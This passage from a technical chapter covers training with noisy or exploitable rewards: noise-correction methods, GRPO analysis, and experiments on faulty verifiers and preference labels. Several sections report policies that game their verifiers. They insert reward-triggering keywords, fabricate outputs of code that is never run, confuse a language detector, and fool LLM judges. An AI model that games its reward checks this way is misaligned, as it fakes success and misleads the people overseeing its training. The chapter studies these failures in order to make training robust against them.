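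All this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls such errors random and contrasts them with systematic errors, which depend on properties such as format and are covered in the next section. The survey also reports measured error rates. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.50.

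The offset $\rho_+$ can make a worse policy earn more reward when the policy controls how long an episode lasts. Suppose the table-cleaning robot earns 1 for a clear table, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step, up to a limit of 20 steps. With the same error rates and no discounting, clearing the table at once earns 0.8 on average, while leaving one crumb for all 20 steps earns 20 × 0.1 = 2. The robot therefore earns more by leaving the crumb, even though $J$ is still 0.7.

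### The backward correction

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted a remedy from supervised learning with noisy labels. They replace each observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. If $a$ replaces an observed 1 and $b$ replaces an observed 0, the two values must satisfy

$$(1-\rho_-)\,a + \rho_-\,b = 1, \qquad \rho_+\,a + (1-\rho_+)\,b = 0$$

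The solution is

$$a = \frac{1-\rho_+}{J}, \qquad b = \frac{-\rho_+}{J}$$

With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. A correct poem then earns 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one earns 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. The robot no longer gains by leaving the crumb, because the reward for those steps averages zero again.

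The correction increases the variance of the reward. A perfect verifier always gives the same poem the same reward, but the corrected reward has a variance of 0.33 for a correct poem and 0.18 for an incorrect one. If half the poems are correct, the total variance rises from 0.25 to 0.51. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, $J$ is only 0.1 and the surrogate values are 6 and −4. The total variance is then about 25, so training requires a great many samples to detect the average difference of 1 between correct and incorrect poems.

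The same method handles rewards with more than two levels. A confusion matrix $C$ lists the probability of observing each level for each true level, and multiplying its inverse by the list of reward levels gives the surrogate rewards. Wang, Liu and Li prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still converges to the optimal policy with these rewards. In their analysis, noise multiplies the number of samples needed by at most about $1/\det(C)^2$. For a binary reward the determinant is $J$, so the factor is about 2 at $J = 0.7$ and 100 at $J = 0.1$. In five Atari games, surrogate rewards raised PPO's average score by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at 30%.

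### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The correction matters less in RLVR, because each episode is one response and subtracting the group mean already removes the offset. Only the scaling by $J$ remains, and GRPO cancels any correction for it made before normalization. The corrected reward $(\tilde r - \rho_+)/J$ is the observed reward shifted and rescaled. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the rescaling.

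The four goldfish poems from the first section had rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correction changes the passing poem's reward to 1.286 and the others to −0.143, with a mean of 0.214 and a standard deviation of 0.619. The advantages remain 1.73 for the passing poem and −0.58 for the others.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, offer two solutions. One is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other keeps GRPO but divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. It takes the variance of the corrected rewards $\hat r$ and subtracts the part that verifier errors contribute:

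$$Z = \widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\rho_-(1-\rho_-) + (1-\bar r)\,\rho_+(1-\rho_+)}{J^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average corrected reward. When half the poems are correct, the estimate averages 0.505 − 0.255 = 0.25, which is the true variance. It is erratic in small groups, however. For example, with error rates of 0.4 and 0.5 and one pass among five responses, $Z$ is −2. A variance can't be negative, so the algorithm uses a small positive constant instead.

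For Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This is equivalent to leaving the rewards unchanged, multiplying the KL coefficient $\beta$ by $J$ and raising the learning rate. El Mansouri and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels changes in the size of the gradient, so the main effect of their correction at $J = 0.7$ should be the same as lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.007.

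The correction could help more if error rates differed between prompts. A policy learns three times as strongly from prompts with a $J$ of 0.9 as from those with a $J$ of 0.3, and correcting them separately would remove this difference. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of rates for all prompts and left finer estimates to future work.

### The forward correction

The backward correction divides by $J$, so its values grow without limit as the verifier gets worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a forward correction that avoids this problem. It weights the updates so that their average has the right direction, without reconstructing the true reward. This requires only the false-negative rate.

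One suitable choice is a weight of $\rho_-$ for an observed 1 and $\rho_- - 1$ for an observed 0. With a false-negative rate of 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct poem then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With a false-positive rate of 0.1, an incorrect poem has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. In general, the average weight is $J(r-1)$. Training lowers the probability of incorrect poems and has no direct effect on correct ones on average, but correct poems become more likely because probabilities sum to one. The false-positive rate changes only the size of the update.

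Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved on uncorrected training in mathematics, and that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method also relies on errors being random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found no significant benefit when the answer key contained a model's own mistakes.

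### Peer rewards

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, remove the offset without knowing either error rate. From each observed reward they subtract another observed reward, drawn at random from a different state and action. Both rewards contain the same offset, so it cancels on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r - \tilde r'] = J\,(r - \mathbb{E}[r'])$$

If half of all poems are correct, a randomly chosen poem gets an average reward of 0.45. The peer reward then averages 0.35 for a correct poem and −0.35 for an incorrect one, which is 0.7 times the true difference from the mean. GRPO already does nearly the same thing by subtracting a group average, which is less noisy than a single random draw. Peer rewards are therefore more useful in games and robotics, where there is no group of responses to the same prompt.

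Wang, Guo and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. The reward was 1 or −1, and each value had the same chance of flipping to the other. The table shows average scores over ten runs. Agents trained on the true reward scored about 195.

| Error rate | Noisy reward | Surrogate reward | Peer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185.2 | 183.9 | 198.5 |
| 0.2 | 168.8 | 165.1 | 195.5 |
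| 0.3 | 177.1 | 192.2 | 174.1 |
| 0.4 | 185.5 | 179.2 | 191.8 |

Peer rewards did best at three of the four error rates. Removing an offset can't explain this, because when rewards of 1 and −1 flip equally often, the average observed reward is the true reward times $J$, with no offset. When noise was low, agents with peer rewards also learned faster than those with the true reward. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the random term may encourage exploration or put the rewards on a scale that is easier to learn from.

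### Does noise change where training ends?

If random errors only shrink the average update, more training might make up for them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, formalise this idea for GRPO. They follow $p$, the share of a policy's responses to one prompt that are wrong. GRPO gives correct responses an average advantage $J/\sigma$ higher than wrong ones, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. With large groups and small steps, $p$ changes over time as

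$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive and the policy sometimes solves the prompt, $p$ falls towards zero however noisy the rewards are. If $J$ is zero it stays where it is, and if $J$ is negative it rises towards one.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps. The slowdown is worse near the end of training, because $\sigma$ also depends on the noise. With the letter check's error rates, the equation gives 70% of the noise-free speed when half the responses are wrong, 47% when a tenth are wrong, and 17% when one in a hundred is. Late in training, a perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary, so GRPO amplifies each rare failure. False negatives keep the rewards varying, so GRPO amplifies the failure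 less. At that stage, reducing the share of wrong responses tenfold multiplies the total time by ten with false negatives, compared with about 3.2 for a perfect verifier.

The equation also predicts that which kind of error is more harmful depends on the policy's success rate. For example, a verifier that rejects 70% of correct responses and one that accepts 70% of wrong responses, with no other errors, both have a $J$ of 0.3. Learning is 2.6 times as fast with the first verifier on a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, but 2.6 times as fast with the second on a prompt that it solves 90% of the time.

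El Mansouri and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about the end point. They prove that training with noisy rewards settles at a strictly lower success rate, however long it continues. Their proof includes a KL penalty. If each update fully optimises the penalised objective, the success rate $s$ on a prompt changes to

$$s_{\text{new}} = \left[1 + \frac{1-s_{\text{ref}}}{s_{\text{ref}}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

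where $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate. Noise lowers $J/\sigma$, so the reward pulls less strongly against the penalty and the two balance at a lower success rate. If the reference model solves a prompt 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, training ends at 68% with perfect rewards and at about 50% with the letter check's error rates.

The two results differ because Rad and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of their main analysis. When they add it, they also find an end point that depends on $J$ and approaches perfect accuracy as $\beta$ goes to zero.

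The penalty probably explains little of the loss in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, where $\beta$ was 0.01. At that value, their formula and its Dr. GRPO equivalent both give an end point above 99.9% for a prompt that the reference model solves 20% of the time, even at $J = 0.1$. The measured losses must come mostly from factors the formula leaves out, such as limited training and imperfect generalisation to test problems.

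### What the experiments found

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped unit-test results at random and used no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
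| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$, as the equation predicts for a model that fails most of the time. The prediction about the end point remains untested because accuracy was still rising when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where it would have ended.

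El Mansouri and colleagues trained two smaller models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They ran each setting once, for ten passes through the data. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| False-positive / false-negative rate | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
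| None | 1.0 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The damage differed greatly between models. On a harder mathematics benchmark, error rates of 0.3 and 0.4 reduced Qwen3-4B's score from 52.2% to 24.9%, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 52.8% to 52.6%.

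The correction improved all 22 of the main Dr. GRPO comparisons, including those with real reward models, which is too consistent to be chance. It is less clear why it helped. Llama-3.2-1B scored up to five points higher with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones, so the correction did something besides remove noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that it acts as regularisation, but a slightly weaker KL penalty shouldn't account for an 11-point gain. A useful control would be an uncorrected run with $\beta$ multiplied by $J$, which should match the corrected run if the correction only weakens the KL penalty.

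Their GRPO experiments also give an idea of how much single runs vary. With one real reward model, the uncorrected run scored 76.5%. Another run corrected the rewards and then divided them by their own standard deviation, which is mathematically the same as no correction, and scored 72.8%. The full correction with $Z$ scored 79.1%, which is 2.6 points above the uncorrected run, a smaller difference than the 3.7 points between the two equivalent runs.

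Part of the damage came from the training setup. The main runs did not use ratio clipping, PPO's limit on how much one update can change the probability of an output. In shorter 50-step runs with Llama-3.2-1B, adding clipping back raised accuracy without the noise correction by about six points at three noise levels. The correction added another four to eight points.

Gupta and Joshi also review results showing that the effect of noise depends heavily on the model. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Some Qwen models improve on this benchmark even with random rewards, so the result may overstate how well training copes with noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst.

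Extra computation does not reliably close the gap between noisy and clean training. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at ICML 2026, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, adding false positives and false negatives and varying the number of responses per prompt. Models trained with noise remained less accurate even with many more responses, and each increase helped less than the one before. This counts against using larger groups to compensate for a poor verifier. It tests Rad and colleagues' prediction about the end point less directly, because their equation already assumes very large groups. Extra responses can remove sampling error, but only more updates can make up for the slowdown from a low $J$.

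In the same study, accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives, the reverse of the Python result. Rad and colleagues' equation is consistent with both results if the models already solved most of the GSM8K problems they trained on, which is plausible for such easy problems.

### Noisy preferences

A comparison between two clips or responses is also a binary label. If annotators press the wrong button with probability $\epsilon$, both error rates equal $\epsilon$ and $J$ is $1 - 2\epsilon$. The share of labels that prefer A becomes

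$$\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Suppose the true reward gap between A and B is 2.2, so A should win 90% of the time, but 10% of labels are flipped. A then wins only 82% of the time, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to this pair gives a gap of 1.5. The fit still ranks A above B, but with this error rate the fitted gap can't exceed 2.2, however large the true gap is. Christiano and colleagues correct for this by assuming that some answers are random and including those errors in the reward model's prediction.

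RIME, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024 for robot tasks, tries to identify individual wrong labels by comparing each label with the reward model's current prediction. It trains on plausible labels, drops unlikely ones and reverses those with a predicted probability near zero. If the thresholds for dropping and reversing were 10% and 0.1%, a misclick on a pair with a reward gap of 1 would stay in the data, because the model gives that label a probability of 27%. RIME would drop a misclick at a gap of 4 and reverse one at a gap of 8, so it catches the errors that would distort training most.

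A correct label also looks like an error when the reward model is wrong. RIME tries to reduce this risk by pretraining the reward model before filtering begins. Gupta and Joshi describe newer work in which label errors depended on features of the behaviour. These errors significantly degraded a leading noise-robust method in some settings, where a method with no explicit denoising often did better.

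### Estimating the error rates

A real verifier's error rates have to be estimated, most directly by running it on outputs whose correctness is known. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494, and changed numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong. One reward model accepted 2% of the wrong solutions and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Another accepted 22% and rejected 32%. A third, for code, accepted 53% and rejected 23%, so its $J$ was only 0.24.

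Their bound gives the number of examples this requires. To estimate $J$ within a relative error $\delta$ with 95% confidence, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2 \ln 80}{\delta^2 J^2}$$

examples each of correct and incorrect outputs. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 1,800 of each at $J = 0.7$ and 88,000 of each at $J = 0.1$. The 747 of each in their experiment guarantee $J$ only within about 18% for the first reward model and 24% for the second. With Dr. GRPO, an error of this size just makes the updates somewhat too large or too small. A larger concern is that solutions with edited numbers may not resemble a policy's real mistakes, so the measured false-positive rate may not apply in training.

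Wang, Liu and Li estimate the error rates without known answers, by observing the reward for the same state and action several times. If the observations are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the true reward is probably 1 and one observation in five was wrong. This method requires the true reward to be deterministic and the errors to vary between observations. It fails for a typical rule-based checker, because a checker that wrongly rejects an answer will reject it every time and so appear to make no errors.

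Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and the small model finds 10 correct answers among 60 of the 600 rejections. That implies about 100 wrongly rejected answers out of 500 correct ones, a false-negative rate of 20%. If the small model also wrongly accepts 5 of the other 50, the estimate rises to 27%. Repeating the check during training keeps the estimate current as the policy's answers change, which a calibration set from before training can't do.

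## Reward errors that depend on what the policy does

If a verifier's mistakes depend on what an answer looks like, training changes how often the verifier makes them. Suppose the letter check on the goldfish poem always passes a poem that only repeats "Goldfish". Training will then lead the policy to write more of those poems, so a false-positive rate measured before training will be too low.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

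Random errors depend only on whether a response is correct, so their rates stay constant during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies systematic errors, which also depend on other features, such as a format, a keyword or a language, so their rates can change. According to Gupta and Joshi, a systematic false positive becomes exploitable when the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

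Suppose a policy writes correct poems 20% of the time, poems that only repeat "Goldfish" 8% of the time, and other incorrect poems 72% of the time. One letter check passes a random tenth of the incorrect poems. Another passes all the repetitive poems, which are also a tenth of the incorrect ones. A third fails every correct poem that contains a quotation mark, and a tenth of them do. None makes any other errors, so each has a J of 0.9. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the exact solution from the first section gives these results:

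| Error | J before training | Correct poems after training | J after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of incorrect poems pass | 0.9 | 99.95% | 0.9 |
| Repetitive poems pass | 0.9 | 71.4% | 0.0 |
| Correct poems with quotation marks fail | 0.9 | 99.98% | 1.0 |

When repetitive poems pass, they earn the same reward as correct ones, so training keeps the original ratio of 20 to 8. Learning stops because nearly every poem the policy still writes earns 1, which makes the GRPO advantages zero. When quotation marks cause the failures, the policy stops using them.

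A real network can end up below 71% because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Repeating a word satisfies the check on any prompt, but a good poem has to fit the request, so repetition may spread across prompts faster than good writing does.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so they could add errors to the reward and still track true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using new problems at every step. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt:

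| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Half of correct answers fail at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Correct answers fail if they use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the right one pass | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any response containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3 | 54.3 |
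| Any response containing "python" passes | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and the formula-marker error mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still ended 13.5 points lower when half of its correct answers failed.

With "Certainly", accuracy rose and then levelled off. The policy put the word at the start of its response and worked through the sum as before. Soon almost every response passed, right or wrong, so the policy had little to learn from. Given 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen policy still solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training, but it was much less consistent.

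With "python", the policy wrote code that was never run and then invented the output. One response gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. Such responses always passed, so training replaced step-by-step working with this method, which almost never gives the right answer.

The same keyword did almost no harm when it earned a false reward only half the time. At 80%, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen run began to recover after about 100 steps. This is probably because correct answers always pass. Once the policy solves more than half of the sums by working them out, doing so earns more reward than writing fake code that passes half the time, but it can never earn more than using a keyword that always works.

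The starting error rate did not predict these outcomes well. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to lower final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began near 1 and its J near zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

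### Predicting the outcome from the trigger

To explain why one keyword caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage each response would have under a perfect verifier. A positive conditional advantage means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. In a group of four with one correct response, a trigger that appears in the correct response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 ≈ 0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong responses has one of −0.58.

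They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of these phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. For "reason step by", the policy kept repeating the prompt and never answered. Rarer phrases with a negative advantage disappeared, while phrases with a positive advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare.

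Gupta and Joshi describe the predictor as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The products for the four phrases in the table are −0.017, −0.008, 0.033 and 0.011. The best result has a product of −0.008 and the worst has one only slightly lower, at −0.017, so engineers need to look at the two factors separately, as Egashira and colleagues do. Gupta and Joshi also say that rewarding "python" half the time is harmless because its conditional advantage is low, but conditional advantage is calculated only from true rewards, so it does not depend on how often the trigger is rewarded.

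Frequency probably matters because the rarer the phrase, the more time the policy has to learn to earn the same reward by solving the sum. Training used groups of four responses, so a phrase with a frequency of 12.8% appears in about 42% of groups, and one with a frequency of 5.9% appears in about 22%.

The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo, but they depend on what the starting model tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 never produced "python", so that error had no effect on it. Accepting near misses only held back the other models, but it made Qwen2.5's accuracy collapse at all but the strictest tolerance. All of these errors were artificial, and the experiments used a single kind of task.

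### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors already present in MBPP, a popular set of short Python tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, so some wrong programs pass. A later project wrote about 105 extra tests for each task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks, rewarding it with the original tests in one condition and the extra tests in the other. The conditions were otherwise identical, with five runs each. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before seeing the results. The original tests would count as harmless on average if the upper bound on the loss was below 1.5 points and false positives did not increase during training.

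After 400 steps, the original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the extra tests, the two conditions differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75. False positives remained at about 15% of rewarded programs. They also did not increase in two other model families, even when Zhang trained those for 800 steps, although Zhang could have missed a moderate increase in one family.

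The bound is less reassuring given how little the model improved. Training raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain.

No single exploit passed the leaky tests on every task. A program that mishandles empty lists might pass the tests for one task, but the same program earns no reward on the next. Zhang examined the tasks with the most persistent false positives and found that the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs on most of them. On the task with the most such errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on one exploit.

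The measured errors also included some that the policy did not make. An audit of all 2,821 false positives for the main model confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs. Most of the others failed the extra tests because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or resource limits.

### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

Wrong answer keys did more damage in experiments by Zhu and Kang. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, replacing some or all of the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. When 10% of the key was wrong, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean training. When all of it was wrong, accuracy was 9.8 points lower, and the policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

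The reward during training did not indicate a problem. It was about two and a half times as high with the wrong answer key as with the correct one, because the model was already likely to give the answers in the wrong key.

Earlier work had reported much smaller losses from the same set of wrong answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the set and removed 16.4% of the answers, mostly because the original answer key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. The earlier policies had therefore learned from some correct labels.

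Averaging J over problems hides the effect of wrong answer keys. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one favourite wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. If the key contains the favourite wrong answer, every right answer fails and 57% of wrong answers pass, so J is −0.57 for this problem. For a similar problem with a correct key, J is 1. If half of the keys are wrong in this way, the pooled J is 0.21. Training then pushes the policy towards right answers on the problems with correct keys and away from them on the others, whereas random errors with the same J should only slow its progress.

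Noise correction based on average rates can't fix this. The pooled false-negative rate is 0.5, so the forward correction from the previous section weights every answer that passes by 0.5 and every answer that fails by −0.5. When a problem's key is wrong, the wrong answer listed in it still gets the positive weight. When Zhu and Kang made half of the key wrong, this correction did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, even with the true noise rates. Four other modified algorithms did no better, and all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

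Leaky tests also make task-specific errors, but they usually still pass correct programs. If a test suite passes every correct program, J stays above zero as long as it fails some wrong ones.

### Preference errors that depend on the clips

People comparing clips also make patterned mistakes, for example when two clips look alike. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated this by flipping 10% to 40% of preference labels on three robot tasks. They trained with RIME, the method from the previous section that filters out labels its reward model finds unlikely. These are average scores over five runs with 30% of labels flipped:

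| Which labels were flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model was least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |

Patterned errors hurt more than random ones on two robots and less on the walker. The differences are uncertain, since standard deviations ranged from about 80 to 230 points.

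RIME keeps wrong labels on pairs that the reward model is unsure about, because neither label looks unlikely. Early in training, the predicted gap between two clips may be near zero even when one is much better, and a wrong label is then very harmful. On HalfCheetah, RIME came first in only 6% of comparisons with three algorithms that do not filter noise.

Errors that follow a pattern can also be less harmful than random ones. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to compare images from CartPole, a pole-balancing task. It got 45.8% of comparisons wrong, yet the policy scored −201, far better than the −2,237 it scored with random errors at the same rate. Most of the mistakes involved nearly identical images, where a wrong choice barely misleads the reward model. But on a harder robot-soccer task, the policy failed under both kinds of error.

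### Why the studies seem to disagree

In a survey of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi argue that the structure of reward errors determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, while the error rate determines how much the policy loses in each case. They use this to explain why one study concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough while Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive. The first study flipped rewards at random, and flipping up to 15% of them lowered performance by less than 2 points. Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys that matched the model's own errors.

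Most of the verifier results above depend on whether a single shortcut earns false rewards on many prompts and whether correct responses are still rewarded. A keyword that always passes is such a shortcut, so it can cause a plateau or a collapse. Leaky tests, which pass some incorrect programs, offer no shared shortcut and still reward correct programs. A wrong answer key also offers no shared shortcut, but it penalises the correct answer.

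Exploitable errors also occur in verifiers that nobody has tampered with. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the policy had to find a rule that classifies examples. The checker tested only the resulting labels, so policies learned to list the labels without finding a rule. True performance stalled from about step 250 while the reward kept rising. Several studies also found that language models acting as judges could be made to approve responses containing no real answer.

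The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most tasks were mathematical, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single random seed. Some Qwen models were probably also trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and Kang used this Qwen model, but their tests included competition problems published after its release. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

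### Remedies and their measured effects

A more accurate verifier is the usual remedy, but the gains are often small. According to Gupta and Joshi, having a small model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Another checker was far more accurate than the standard one on fixed answers, yet using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. The choice of verifier mattered more in a programming experiment, where the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. In the logic benchmark, checking equivalent versions of each problem closed the loophole, because a list of labels does not carry over between versions.

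Repairing labels had a larger effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. One researcher corrected each faulty example and another verified the correction. Training on the repaired examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% higher accuracy across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. Training on the original examples with the forward correction gave 5.1% to 16.3% lower accuracy than training on the repaired ones.

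An audit that takes little compute can identify which leaky test suites to repair first. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives, but Zhang's main result suggests that this would do little to improve the ability of models of this size.

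When nobody can repair the verifier, an engineer can use a trusted check on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that one trusted step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. With the "python" error, however, training avoided collapse only when every second step was trusted.

In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then passed every response, so the policy learned only from the trusted steps. If only one step in ten has a trusted check, progress may therefore be up to ten times slower than with a reliable verifier at every step.

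## Learning a reward when most data has no label

Trusted checks take time, so most of an agent's behaviour is never checked. A table-cleaning robot that practises overnight records thousands of clips, and its owner may label only a few dozen, often just the successful ones. A reward model can still learn from the unlabelled clips, but only with some assumption about what they contain.

### Unlabelled behaviour is not failed behaviour

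The simplest approach is to train a classifier to recognise success, using the labelled successes as positive examples and all other clips as negative ones. Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 clips, 300 of which end with a clear table, and the owner has labelled 30 of those. The classifier then trains on 970 "failures", of which 270 are really successes. If nothing distinguishes the 30 labelled clips from the other 270, the best prediction for any successful clip is 30/300, or 10%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold rejects every clip.

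The ranking is still right, because failed clips score 0%. In the terms used for random errors, this labelling has no false positives and a false-negative rate of 90%, so J is 0.1. But a neural network can reduce its training loss further by finding a feature that distinguishes the 30 clips from the rest. If the owner recorded them all in the afternoon, the classifier can learn to recognise afternoon light, and a clear table at night gets no reward.

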